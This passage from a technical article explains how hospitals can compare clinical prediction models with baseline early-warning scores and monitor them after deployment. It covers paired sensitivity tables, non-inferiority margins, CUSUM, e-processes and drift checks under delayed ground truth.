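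Churpek and colleagues found that eCARTv5 had an AUROC of 0.828 on patients admitted in 2023 and 2024, compared with 0.767 for NEWS. *Complex models, marginal benefits*, a Danish study of 2.16 million admissions, found a smaller gain. Its machine-learning model had an AUROC of 0.932 for predicting death within 24 hours, compared with 0.902 for NEWS. The largest gain in net benefit at any threshold was equivalent to correctly identifying 1.8 more deaths per 10,000 patients. Deaths within a day are rare, so even a much better ranking finds few extra patients. The study did not count transfers to intensive care, for which the model may offer a larger benefit.

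### A weaker score in a useful programme

At Stanford, the Epic Deterioration Index was part of a programme that seems to have helped patients. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues studied 9,938 patients on four general wards in 2021 and 2022 (*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, 2024). When a patient's score reached 65 out of 100, the nurse and doctor received an alert to meet and go through a checklist of possible causes.

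The researchers used a regression discontinuity design because patients who had alerts were sicker than patients without them, so comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading. A patient whose highest score is 64.9 is about as ill as one whose highest score is 65.1, but only the second sets off an alert. The researchers drew one line through the outcomes of patients below 65 and another through the outcomes of those above it. Any jump between the lines at 65 is an estimate of the combined effect of the alert and the meeting.

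They found a drop of 10.4 percentage points in escalations, which they defined as rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. Data from before the programme showed no significant jump at 65, which supports the view that the programme caused the drop. But the estimate relies on 963 patients within seven points of the threshold and may not apply to anyone much sicker or healthier. The 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and it includes zero when the analysis includes patients more than nine points from the threshold. Deaths did not change significantly. Rapid response calls may also have fallen because the bedside meeting sometimes replaced them, without making the patient any better off.

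A larger programme in New Jersey used the same index. According to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026), a score above 60 sent a notification straight to the rapid response team's phones, unless the patient had set off a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the 11 hospitals involved, reported that mortality among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% before the programme to 18.6% after it. The share of these patients seen by a rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Because this compares the hospitals with their own past, other improvements in care may explain some of the fall in mortality. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than to the algorithm itself.

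These results are compatible with the Yale study because the two studies measured different things. Edelson and colleagues compared how well six scores identify patients who are about to deteriorate. Gallo and colleagues compared patients who received an alert and a response with similar patients who received neither. Suppose 100 patients are about to deteriorate. Based on the Yale data, the Epic index would find about 30 of them at a threshold of 65. If staff can prevent a third of those deteriorations, the programme helps ten patients. A score that finds 50 of the 100 would help none of them if staff ignored its alerts.

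Neither Stanford nor the New Jersey hospitals tested NEWS with the same staff response as the model, so NEWS might have done just as well or better. To decide whether the model is worth keeping, a hospital has to test both methods with the same staff and instructions.

### Counting the cases where the methods disagree

eCARTv5 and NEWS caught nearly the same number of deteriorating patients at Yale, but the totals don't show whether they caught the same ones. A paired table records what both methods did for each patient. The numbers below are invented and cover 200 patients who deteriorated.

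| | Baseline flags | Baseline does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| Model does not flag | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The model's sensitivity is 150 out of 200, or 75%, and the baseline's is 130 out of 200, or 65%. Both methods flagged 110 patients and neither flagged 30, so the difference comes entirely from the 60 discordant cases. The model alone flagged 40 of these and the baseline alone flagged 20, which makes the difference (40 − 20) / 200, or 10 percentage points.

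A different sample of patients might have given a different split, so the hospital also needs a margin of error. If b and c are the numbers of the two kinds of discordant case and n is the number of patients, the standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. Here that is √58 / 200, or about 3.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about 2.5 to 17.5 points. If the hospital had tested the methods on two separate groups of 200 patients and found the same sensitivities, the interval would have been wider, from about 1 to 19 points. Pairing removes some of the noise because the easy and difficult patients are the same for both methods.

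The baseline also found 20 patients whom the model missed. A hospital that replaced NEWS with this model would find more patients overall but miss those 20, so it should look at who they were. They might all have had the same illness, for example, or come from the same ward.

The table also leaves out patients who did not deteriorate. A model can gain ten percentage points of sensitivity by raising more alerts, so the hospital should either compare the model and the baseline at the same number of alerts or add a second table of false alerts.

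### How much worse is acceptable?

A hospital may accept a model with slightly lower sensitivity than the baseline if it gives far fewer false alerts. The non-inferiority margin is the largest loss of sensitivity the hospital will accept. The model passes only if the whole 95% interval for its loss of sensitivity, not just the observed value, is within the margin.

Suppose the margin is five points and another 200 deteriorations produce 28 cases that only the model flags and 32 that only the baseline flags. The model is two points behind, which is within the margin, but the interval runs from 9.6 points behind to 5.6 ahead. The data are therefore consistent with a shortfall almost twice the margin and with a model that is better than the baseline. If this result comes before launch, the hospital should keep the model in shadow mode while it collects more cases.

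If the two methods are equally sensitive and disagree on 30% of deteriorating patients, as in these examples, it takes about 460 deteriorations to narrow the confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity to five percentage points either side. The invented wards, with 50 deteriorations a month, would take more than nine months to reach that number, and the model would still have only about a 50% chance of passing. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of cases needed.

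Clinicians can set the margin by considering how it would affect patients. With a five-point shortfall, the model would miss ten more of every 200 patients who deteriorate. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the hospital gets in return and whether nurses would notice those ten patients anyway. The hospital should set the margin before it sees the results, because it is easy to justify a wider margin after a popular model has failed a narrow one.

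### Objections to keeping a baseline

A baseline can change too. The Royal College of Physicians revised NEWS in 2017, adding a second oxygen scale for patients with a particular kind of respiratory failure and points for new confusion. In the Yale study, the two versions ranked patients about equally well, but NEWS2 needed a threshold of 6 to come close to the sensitivity of NEWS at a threshold of 5. A hospital that changed versions but kept the old threshold would therefore change the comparison even if the model stayed the same. Measurement habits can also change. Churpek and colleagues found signs that one health system recorded breathing rate, an input to NEWS, less often than the others, especially in the later data.

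The hospital can fix the version and threshold of the score it uses for measurement. When an official revision arrives, it can run the old and new versions side by side for a while. It can't hold the quality of nursing constant, and shouldn't want to, because if the model's lead disappears when nurses take better measurements, the model no longer has an advantage. A baseline that gets worse is more dangerous. If the model's sensitivity falls from 75% to 68% while NEWS falls from 65% to 55%, the model's lead grows from 10 points to 13 even though both methods now miss more patients. The hospital therefore needs a minimum standard for the model as well as a comparison with the baseline.

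Cost is a weaker objection to a points score than to the other baselines, because the calculation is automatic and only the measurements are expensive. The Danish researchers estimated that leaving out blood pressure and temperature would free the equivalent of 98 full-time staff a year, with at most 1.7 fewer deaths correctly identified per 10,000 patients. Dropping NEWS would not necessarily save that staff time, though, because the AI models need many of the same measurements. For example, the lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours is among the most important inputs to eCARTv5. Keeping NEWS as a fallback also adds training costs, since staff who never use a method lose the skill. Human practice and concurrent groups cost more to study, so a hospital might examine them only at launch and after major changes.

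The ethical objection is that once a model is known to be better, nobody should have to be treated without it. This applies to a concurrent control group, but not to a score that runs in the background, where patients still get the model's alerts. In the trial of 74 units, the difference in mortality was one death for every 250 patients. If that effect held elsewhere, a control ward with 2,500 admissions a year would have ten more deaths a year than it would with the system. A hospital with evidence that strong would find it very hard to justify a permanent control group.

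Few models have evidence like that. A better AUROC doesn't establish that patients do better, and Gallo and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial of deterioration alerts that found no significant difference in transfers to intensive care. Where the benefit is still uncertain, patients in the control group may be no worse off, and they avoid any harm the model does. Hospitals can also learn a good deal without a control group by studying patients on either side of an alert threshold, as Stanford did, or by introducing a new version in stages. They can also withhold a small random share of alerts, which is done mainly to correct for the effect of alerts on outcomes, but this needs its own ethical justification.

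## How can a test run continuously without constant false alarms?

A hospital that stores the model's score next to each patient's NEWS could test every week whether the model was now performing worse than NEWS. Significance tests usually allow a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a model exactly as good as NEWS would fail about one test in twenty. Over a year of 52 independent tests, the hospital would have about a 93% chance (1 − 0.95^52) of at least one false alarm, and would average two or three.

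Testing all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest week's, slows this build-up but doesn't stop it. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a stream of results with a success rate of 60% that never changed, and calculated a standard lower confidence bound on that rate. When they looked once, the bound was wrongly above 60% about one time in ten, as intended. The share of streams with at least one such error quickly passed 10% when they looked repeatedly as data arrived.

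A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed chance of a false alarm equally among the tests, so with 52 tests each may have only about a 0.1% chance. This is stricter than necessary when the tests share data, and the hospital has to know in advance how many tests it will run. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried giving half of the allowed chance to the first test, a quarter to the second and so on, so that it never runs out. The later tests got so little of it that their confidence intervals stopped narrowing, however much data arrived.

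Some widely used detectors raise false alarms in far more than one test in twenty. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five of them once a day for 30 simulated days on batches of census records. Every batch came from the same data, so every alarm was false. The population stability index, which banks use to monitor loan models, raised an alarm on all 30 days when a batch held 50 records, on 29 days with 100 records, and on one or two days with 200. The index sorts each variable into bins, ten in this test, and adds up the differences from older data. With 50 records, a bin holds about five, so chance alone produces large differences. A ward that sent such a detector 50 patients a day would learn nothing from its alarms. For other detectors, the paper's detailed counts are the same with and without a Bonferroni correction, although Singh concludes that the correction cut false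 alarms.

### Control charts and CUSUM

The simplest control chart, the Shewhart chart, uses only the latest figure, so it can be very slow to detect a small change (Halme and Koivunen, 2026, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*). For example, if a weekly figure follows a bell curve and the upper limit is three standard deviations above its average, a false alarm occurs about once every 14 years. If the average then rises by one standard deviation, each week's figure has only a 2.3% chance of crossing the limit, so the alarm takes about 44 weeks on average.

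CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations instead. For each new observation xₙ, it compares how likely that observation would be after a change, f₁(xₙ), with how likely it would be if all were normal, f₀(xₙ). It adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log(f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ)))

The alarm sounds when W passes a threshold b. With b set to give fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart, CUSUM detects the same rise of one standard deviation in about ten weeks.

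Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, applied CUSUM to two commercial products that read chest X-rays. They tracked how often each product reported each finding, which can be done without knowing the correct diagnosis, and looked for a doubling or halving of the odds. Their method adjusts for the patient's age and sex. If a product normally reports a finding in 20% of patients in one age and sex group, doubling the odds would raise this to 33%. When testing for that doubling, each report of the finding adds log(0.33/0.20), or 0.51, to the total, and each X-ray without it subtracts 0.18. In a group with a normal rate of 5%, a report adds 0.64 and its absence subtracts only 0.05, because the finding is rarer in that group.

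For each finding, they simulated 5,000 runs in which nothing changed and set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of the runs would cross it. Because that 5% applies to each finding separately, a product that reports many findings is more likely to set off a false alarm somewhere. On stored X-rays from one NHS trust, most findings stayed stable. A second trust's raw data had passed the platform's 30-day storage limit before the researchers extracted them, so the same analysis was not possible there. The study tested whether the charts could run in a hospital, but not whether they would catch a real fault, and some of its authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) also used control charts, in a real-time evaluation of a model that predicts blood-culture results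 in emergency patients.

Raising the threshold b reduces false alarms but delays detection. The average run length is the average number of observations before a false alarm, and for CUSUM it is at least e to the power b. The delay after a real change grows only in proportion to b. As Halme and Koivunen explain, the delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the run length, so each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds roughly the same number of observations to the delay. That number is smaller for a big change, because each observation adds more to the CUSUM total.

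### Planned looks in clinical trials

Clinical trial researchers have a similar problem, because they want to stop early if one treatment is clearly better. In a group sequential design, they fix the number of analyses in advance and demand stronger evidence at each one than a single test would require. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares the three best-known sets of limits for a trial with five evenly spaced analyses. Pocock's limits require a p-value below about 0.016 every time. Peto's require 0.001 at the first four analyses and 0.05 at the last. The O'Brien–Fleming limits are very strict at first, because early results are the least stable, and loosen to about 0.04 at the end.

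A newer version, alpha spending, lets researchers change the dates of the looks as long as they know how much data they plan to collect in total. A Brazilian trial of clot removal after stroke planned to enroll 690 patients and took its first look when 174 had completed follow-up. The limit for that look was a one-sided p-value of 0.0125. The result was 0.004, and the trial stopped. Ciolino and colleagues stress that such limits should guide the board overseeing a trial but not bind the board.

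This approach suits a hospital evaluation with a planned end. A comparison in shadow mode that needs 460 deteriorations, for example, could include four early looks. It fits less well once the model is in use, because nobody knows how long the model will stay in use. A hospital that renewed its 5% false-alarm allowance every year would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years.

### An e-process on discordant cases

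An e-process needs no planned end. It works like a gambler's stake that starts at 1, and each new case multiplies it by some amount. If the hypothesis is true, the game is fair or worse for the gambler, meaning that the multipliers average no more than 1, so the stake is unlikely ever to become large. Ville's inequality states that the chance of it ever reaching a value c is then at most 1/c. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) points out that for a deployed model this limit on false alarms holds no matter when or why someone stops monitoring.

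For example, a hospital can track the discordant cases among deteriorating patients, where only one method flagged the patient. The method that did so wins the case. The hypothesis is that the baseline wins at most half of these cases. The evidence against this hypothesis starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.4 when the baseline wins and by 0.6 when the model wins. If the two methods win equally often, the average multiplier is (1.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 1, and if the model wins more often, it is below 1. When the hypothesis is true, the evidence therefore has at most a 1 in 20, or 5%, chance of ever reaching 20 and setting off a false alarm, whether the hospital checks every week or after every patient.

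If the baseline wins the first two cases, the model wins the third, and the baseline wins the next two, the evidence starts at 1 and moves to 1.4, 1.96, 1.18, 1.65 and 2.30. The earliest possible alarm comes after nine cases, if the baseline wins them all and brings the evidence to 20.7.

Suppose the model becomes worse and the baseline starts to win 70% of discordant cases. The logarithm of the evidence then rises by an average of 0.7 × log 1.4 + 0.3 × log 0.6, or about 0.082, per case. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the alarm takes about 3.0 / 0.082, or 36 discordant cases. Polson and colleagues prove that this ratio is a good approximation to the average delay for e-processes of this kind. At 20 discordant cases a month, the delay is 1.8 months, and by then the model has missed about 14 more patients than the baseline. The delay varies widely by chance, with a standard deviation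 of about 28 cases.

The multipliers depend on the size of change the hospital wants to catch. If the baseline wins 70% of cases rather than half, a win for it is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely and a loss is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as likely. If the baseline wins only 55%, these multipliers shrink the evidence on average, and the alarm will probably never come even though the model is worse than the baseline. Multipliers of 1.1 and 0.9 would catch that smaller change, but only after about 600 cases, or two and a half years. They would also need about 85 cases to catch the change to 70%. A hospital that doesn't know what size of change to expect can run both versions and average their evidence, which keeps the 5% limit.

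A non-inferiority margin also lengthens the delay before the alarm. If the two methods disagree on 30% of deteriorating patients and the hospital accepts a five-point loss of sensitivity, the baseline may win up to 58% of the discordant cases before the model fails its standard. The multipliers for this hypothesis are 1.2 and 0.72. If the baseline then starts to win 70%, the alarm takes about 103 cases instead of 36, or just over five months.

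The guarantee holds only if, whatever has happened so far, the baseline has at most an even chance of winning the next case while the hypothesis is true. If one faulty monitor spoils the readings of five patients on the same ward, the five results reflect one event, and multiplying all five exaggerates the evidence.

*Who Drifted* (2026) compared an e-process with a rolling z-test, which the paper describes as the industry default, for monitoring language models that grade the answers of other AI systems. The z-test gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. On the same data, the e-process gave false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams and still detected between 83% and 100% of the real changes.

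### When a good record delays the alarm

The estimate of 36 cases applies if the model gets worse on the first day. Suppose instead that the model first wins 40 of 60 discordant cases, which shrinks the evidence to about one millionth. When the baseline then starts to win 70%, the evidence has to grow from one millionth to 20 before the alarm sounds. This takes about 203 cases, or ten months, during which the model misses about 81 more patients than the baseline. If the good period had lasted for 1,000 cases, the alarm would take about 2,800 cases, or nearly twelve years, to detect the same change.

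Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, describe a version that never lets the evidence fall below 1 before the next case. If L is the multiplier for the new case, the update is

Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

This is equivalent to CUSUM, since taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions and the floor of 1 into a floor of 0. A good record no longer delays the alarm, but Ville's inequality no longer applies. Because the evidence can always start again from 1, a lucky run for the baseline will eventually push it over any threshold. A threshold of c guarantees only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least c discordant cases. With a threshold of 20, that would be one month, so the hospital has to set it much higher. A threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average wait of at least just over four years. Detecting the change to 70% then takes about 84 cases, or 4.2 months.

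A false alarm can still come early when the average wait is 1,000 cases. If the average were exactly 1,000, the chance of a false alarm in any one year would be about 21%. In this example, though, the guarantee is very cautious. The average wait is about 16,000 cases when two methods are evenly matched and the cases are independent. A threshold of about 65 would be enough for an average of 1,000 and would shorten the delay to about 50 cases. Shin and colleagues advise against tuning the threshold this way unless one knows well how the data behave when nothing is wrong.

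The hospital can also avoid most of the penalty while keeping the 5% limit. It can start a new e-process with every case and divide the allowance among the processes, giving the one that starts at case k a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), so that the weights add up to 1. A process that starts just after the 60 good cases has a weight of 1/3,782, so its evidence must reach about 76,000 to bring the weighted total to 20. That takes about 137 cases.

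| Version | Limit on false alarms | Delay if the model is worse from the start | Delay after 60 good cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One e-process, threshold 20 | At most a 5% chance, ever | 36 cases (1.8 months) | 203 cases (10 months) |
| Weighted start dates, threshold 20 | At most a 5% chance, ever | 45 cases (2.2 months) | 137 cases (6.8 months) |
| Evidence never below 1, threshold 1,000 | At least 1,000 cases between false alarms, on average | 84 cases (4.2 months) | 84 cases (4.2 months) |

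With weighted start dates, the delay still grows the longer the model has done well, but slowly. After 1,000 good cases, it is about 204 cases. Shin and colleagues note that the delay has no upper limit, because the method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. For a model that may stay in use for years, an occasional false alarm is probably easier to accept than a delay that keeps growing, especially if staff can check an alarm quickly. The choice of version depends on how much harm each month of delay does, which in turn depends on the consequences of stopping.

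### Testing whether errors have risen

The test on discordant cases compares the model with NEWS. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test whether the model's own error rate has risen too far since launch. Suppose 10% of the model's predictions were wrong in a test of 1,000 cases. The true rate could be higher, so the procedure starts from an upper confidence bound on it, say 12.5%. The hospital adds its tolerance, say five points, which sets the alarm threshold at 17.5%. As outcomes arrive after launch, software calculates a lower confidence bound on the current error rate, using a type of bound that stays valid however often it is recalculated. The alarm sounds when this lower bound rises above 17.5%.

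The hospital gives half of its 5% allowance to each bound, so the chance that a harmless change ever sets off the alarm is at most 5%. Uncertainty about the original error rate makes the monitoring test more lenient, so a small test before launch delays alarms for years. The hospital could also set a fixed limit, such as 80% accuracy. It could compare the model with NEWS in this way by tracking the difference between the two methods' errors on each patient.

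The researchers tested the procedure in 2021 on simulated data and deliberately corrupted pictures. In one experiment, a network that reads handwritten digits received batches of 50 images, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently set off an alarm, but shifting them did, although people would find shifted digits the easiest to read. In another, a system listed several possible objects for each photograph, and its coverage was the share of lists that included the right one. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently lowered coverage by more than five percentage points. These experiments showed that the test could avoid alarms over changes that look serious but do little harm. They did not involve patients, and the correct answers were available immediately.

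When the error rate keeps changing, the test tracks the average error rate since launch, so a good early record delays the alarm here too. If a model errs on 10% of its first 1,000 cases and 30% of later ones, the average takes another 600 cases to reach 17.5%, and the lower bound takes longer still. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point. As with the evidence that never falls below 1, this guarantees only an average time between false alarms.

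### A monitor for calibration

A model's probabilities can become inaccurate while it still ranks cases well, as happened with EuroSCORE. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, an e-process for this problem. It suits models that forecast a number, such as the length of a hospital stay, with a range of uncertainty. Once the outcome is known, the software records where it fell among the forecast's percentiles. Outcomes spread evenly across the percentiles if the model is well calibrated and pile up at both ends if it is overconfident.

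PITMonitor ranks each new percentile among all the earlier ones and bets that future ranks will follow the pattern of past ranks. As long as calibration is stable, the ranks have no pattern and the bets gain nothing on average. The method therefore needs no clean reference period, but it doesn't detect poor calibration that was present from the start. It can also raise an alarm when calibration improves, so staff must check which way the percentiles moved.

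Farran simulated 10,000 streams for each of three kinds of change. Each stream had 2,500 stable observations followed by 2,500 after the change began. PITMonitor gave a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delays were very different, as a comparison with ADWIN shows. ADWIN, an older method, compares recent data with earlier data and adjusts how far back it looks.

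| Type of change | PITMonitor's average delay (observations) | ADWIN's average delay (observations) |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all kinds of case | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, affecting all kinds of case | 189 | 27 |
| Local at first, then spreading in steps | 1,919 | 115 |

In the local case, the change initially affected only some kinds of input, and PITMonitor usually missed it until it had spread. Collecting 1,919 observations takes about two months at 1,000 outcomes a month, but more than three years at 50 a month. ADWIN was faster in all three cases and had fewer false alarms, at 0.9%, though that rate might rise over longer periods because ADWIN doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms over a whole stream.

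In Farran's test, ADWIN, which compares windows of data, did best on gradual change, while Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, gave false alarms in 99.6% of streams. These results complicate the advice in a radiology paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, which recommends CUSUM for small, gradual changes because window methods tend to miss them. However, Farran had left the older methods at their default settings. In *Who Drifted*, Page–Hinkley stayed within its false-alarm limit once the researchers had tuned it on suitable data, although it then missed a subtle change. A hospital should therefore test any detector on a stretch of its own past data in which the model did well, and count the alarms.

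Farran's guarantee assumes that the percentiles follow the same distribution while the model is healthy. A model whose errors rise every winter would break that assumption, and the false-alarm rate could exceed 5%. Detection can also fail after a long stable period, because the software gradually adds new data to the history it compares them with. Farran suggests resetting the record periodically or adding a faster detector with weaker guarantees.

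### Subgroups and many models

A change may affect only one group of patients, such as the very old or those on a single ward, and the average across all patients can hide it. But monitoring each extra group adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a hospital runs 20 models and monitors each in five groups of patients. With a 5% limit on each of the 100 e-processes, it could eventually have up to five false alarms on average. To limit the chance of any false alarm to 5%, it can raise the threshold for each e-process from 20 to 2,000. The delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold, so detecting the change to 70% would take about 92 discordant cases instead of 36.

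The correction adds only a modest delay for a large group. A group with a tenth of the patients has only two discordant cases a month, so collecting 92 would take nearly four years. The lack of cases delays the alarm more than the correction does, since even 36 cases would take a year and a half.

A hospital may prefer to accept some false alarms as long as most alarms are real. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false. One method for controlling it, e-Benjamini–Hochberg, lowers the threshold when several groups show evidence at once. With 100 groups, one e-process per group, and a 5% limit on the false discovery rate, a single group must reach an evidence value of 2,000 to trigger an alarm on its own, but ten groups can trigger alarms together if each reaches 200.

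Long-term monitoring makes this harder. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that a method with a finite average run length cannot limit the false discovery rate for every rule about when to stop. Even if nothing ever changes, such a method will eventually raise an alarm, so anyone who stops at the first alarm will report a false one. The paper proposes letting the permitted error grow with the expected length of monitoring. For example, to keep the false discovery rate below 10% over an expected 1,000 observations, the hospital would allow 0.0001 per observation. It could instead use plain e-processes and keep an ordinary limit, but then a good record would again delay the alarm.

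If many models fail together because a laboratory feed has broken, it may be better to combine their evidence into a single alarm. The combined alarm can detect a shared fault sooner because moderate evidence from many models adds up. It doesn't identify which models have changed, so staff would have to work that out afterwards.

### Should every hospital run such tests?

Dolin and colleagues argue that statistically valid tests should be standard for clinical AI. They cite a review that found post-launch monitoring plans for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA. They think current monitoring is too manual and sporadic, and that patients may be harmed before clinicians notice a decline in performance. A test with stated error rates would let a hospital, a manufacturer and a regulator apply the same rule to the same data. They also want tests that detect when errors become concentrated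 in particular groups of patients, because an average would miss this.

As an alternative, they consider retraining the model continuously. Such a model would need a frequent supply of correct answers to learn from, could adapt to random noise, and would leave auditors without a fixed version to examine. They also doubt monitoring methods that assume patients arrive in effectively random order, because season, hospital and treatment all link one patient's data to another's. The same doubt applies to PITMonitor.

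Most of the tests that Dolin and colleagues list, such as the t-test, compare two fixed samples. A hospital that ran one of them every week would have a 93% chance of a false alarm within a year. Continuous monitoring needs the sequential versions, which they also mention. Limiting false alarms doesn't guarantee that a test will detect a decline, since a test that never raises an alarm also meets the limit. Before launch, a hospital should calculate how long its test would take to detect a decline that matters to patients.

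At a small hospital with two discordant cases a month instead of 20, the delays of 36, 84 and 203 cases would last 18 months, three and a half years and eight and a half years. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that scarce outcomes weaken the tests, especially in small groups of patients. Valid tests can still be worth running at such a hospital, but years without an alarm would be poor evidence that the model is safe.

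A small hospital could accept a higher risk of false alarms to detect problems sooner. Lowering the alarm threshold from 20 to 5 raises the chance of ever having a false alarm to as much as 20%, but the test then needs only about 20 discordant cases, or ten months, to detect a problem. That may be reasonable if an alarm leads only to a closer look at the model.

Hospitals whose data are independent can also pool their evidence by multiplying their results, so ten hospitals with evidence of 1.35 each have about 20 together. *Differentially Private E-Values* (Csillag and Mesquita, 2025) shows how each hospital could add random noise to its result to protect patients' privacy while keeping the limit on false alarms. On average, the noise reduces the evidence by the same amount whatever the size of the dataset, so it affects small hospitals most.

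Pooling works best for a fault that all the hospitals share, such as a bad software update from the manufacturer. If the model fails at one hospital and does well at nine, the nine good results shrink the product, and the pooled test can miss the failure. That hospital still has to find the problem itself. With only two discordant cases a month, its clinicians can read the full record of each one.

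## How can performance be measured when the right answer is late, costly or disputed?

A hospital learns within a day whether a patient who set off a deterioration alert got worse, but other models' predictions can take much longer to check. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its outcome the blind period. A bank may not learn that a card payment was fraudulent until the customer complains days or weeks later. In medicine the wait can last months or years, and it adds to the detection delay. If a monitoring test needs 1.8 months of cases to raise an alarm, and each outcome takes three months to arrive, the alarm comes almost five months after the model got worse.

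Hospitals have to pay experts to produce some answers, so they often check only a small sample. Software can instead extract labels from radiologists' written reports, but it makes mistakes. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that doctors write more negatively about obese patients. If a hospital began to see more of these patients, the extracted labels could become less accurate and hide a change in the model's performance.

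For other cases, nobody looks for the right answer. Chest X-rays make up about 40% of diagnostic imaging, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) examines a proposal to let software report normal films without a radiologist. UK rules currently forbid this because a human has to sign each report. If the rules changed, hospitals would lose their usual way of finding mistakes, looking for discrepancies in radiologists' reports. A cancer on a film that the software called normal might stay unknown until the patient became ill.

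Experts may also disagree about the right answer. Nash and colleagues found no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. One study they cite counted a film as normal only if it had no chronic changes or anatomical variations, and put films with minor findings in a separate "unremarkable" group. Software that passes a film with an old scar as normal makes an error under this strict definition, but may not under a looser one. A hospital therefore has to write down its definition before it counts errors.

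### Checking the data instead of the answers

Drift checks don't need the right answers. They can use either the model's inputs, such as X-ray images, or its outputs, such as the share of images it labels abnormal.

Kore and colleagues tried both on 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020. One neural network reduced each image to 512 numbers. The model under test supplied another 14, one for each finding it looks for. A statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy then measured how far a newer set of images was from an older set. Software repeatedly shuffled images between the two sets and measured again to find how large a distance chance alone would produce.

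The combined check detected the arrival of COVID-19 in 2020, though with a delay. The model's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, hardly changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. The result also means that a drift alarm is weak evidence that a hospital's model has lost accuracy. However, the steady AUROC does not fully establish that the model still worked, because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings and the labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports. In artificial tests, the accuracy for individual findings sometimes changed when the average did not.

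The check also needed a lot of data. With 4,000 images in each set, it detected an influx of men only when extra male patients made up 40% of the newer set. With 500 images, it never detected one. A small radiology provider might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. The check was also more sensitive to some groups than others, and the researchers could not explain why. An extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alert, but it took an extra 30% of patients aged 65 or over.

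Drift sometimes coincides with a loss of accuracy. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. When the researchers switched to images from another manufacturer's equipment, or to patients of a different age, their test detected drift and the model's AUROC fell.

But similar changes in the inputs can have opposite effects on accuracy. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) took a model that predicts income from US census data and moved it from California to Washington, DC, and South Dakota. The average inputs shifted by a comparable amount in both places, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota, a difference that a check on the inputs alone could not have detected.

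Checking a model's outputs is more relevant than checking its internal representation of the input, since a change that never reaches the outputs can't affect a decision. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and ran them through two models. A check on the models' internal representation of the images raised an alarm in 97% of the tests, compared with 52% for a check on the outputs. When the researchers changed the internal representation without changing any output, the internal check raised an alarm all six times and the output check never did.

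In the main experiment, the shift in the models' average probabilities was the best predictor of how much the Brier score, which measures the error in those probabilities, would worsen, but it predicted the fall in AUROC poorly. Even the output check therefore has to match the harm the hospital is worried about. The changes were artificial, and both models had AUROCs below the study's minimum of 0.75, but the six-out-of-six result also appeared in two better models.

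Neither check can detect a change that affects only the outcomes. Solozobov used about 590,000 card transactions to simulate periods of 30 to 180 days in which outcomes were not yet known. A combination of checks detected every change that involved the inputs, but missed the changes in which the same kinds of transaction became more or less likely to be fraudulent. Fraudsters can cause such changes deliberately by making their payments look ordinary. On a ward, a new treatment could cause a similar change, because patients would arrive with the same vital signs as before but fewer would deteriorate.

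A drift check is still useful for deciding when to pay for labels, as Kore and colleagues suggest. A hospital that can't afford to have experts check films every month could have them check films after a drift alarm. It would also need some expert checks at regular intervals, because outcomes can change without setting off an alarm.

### Predicting the model's errors

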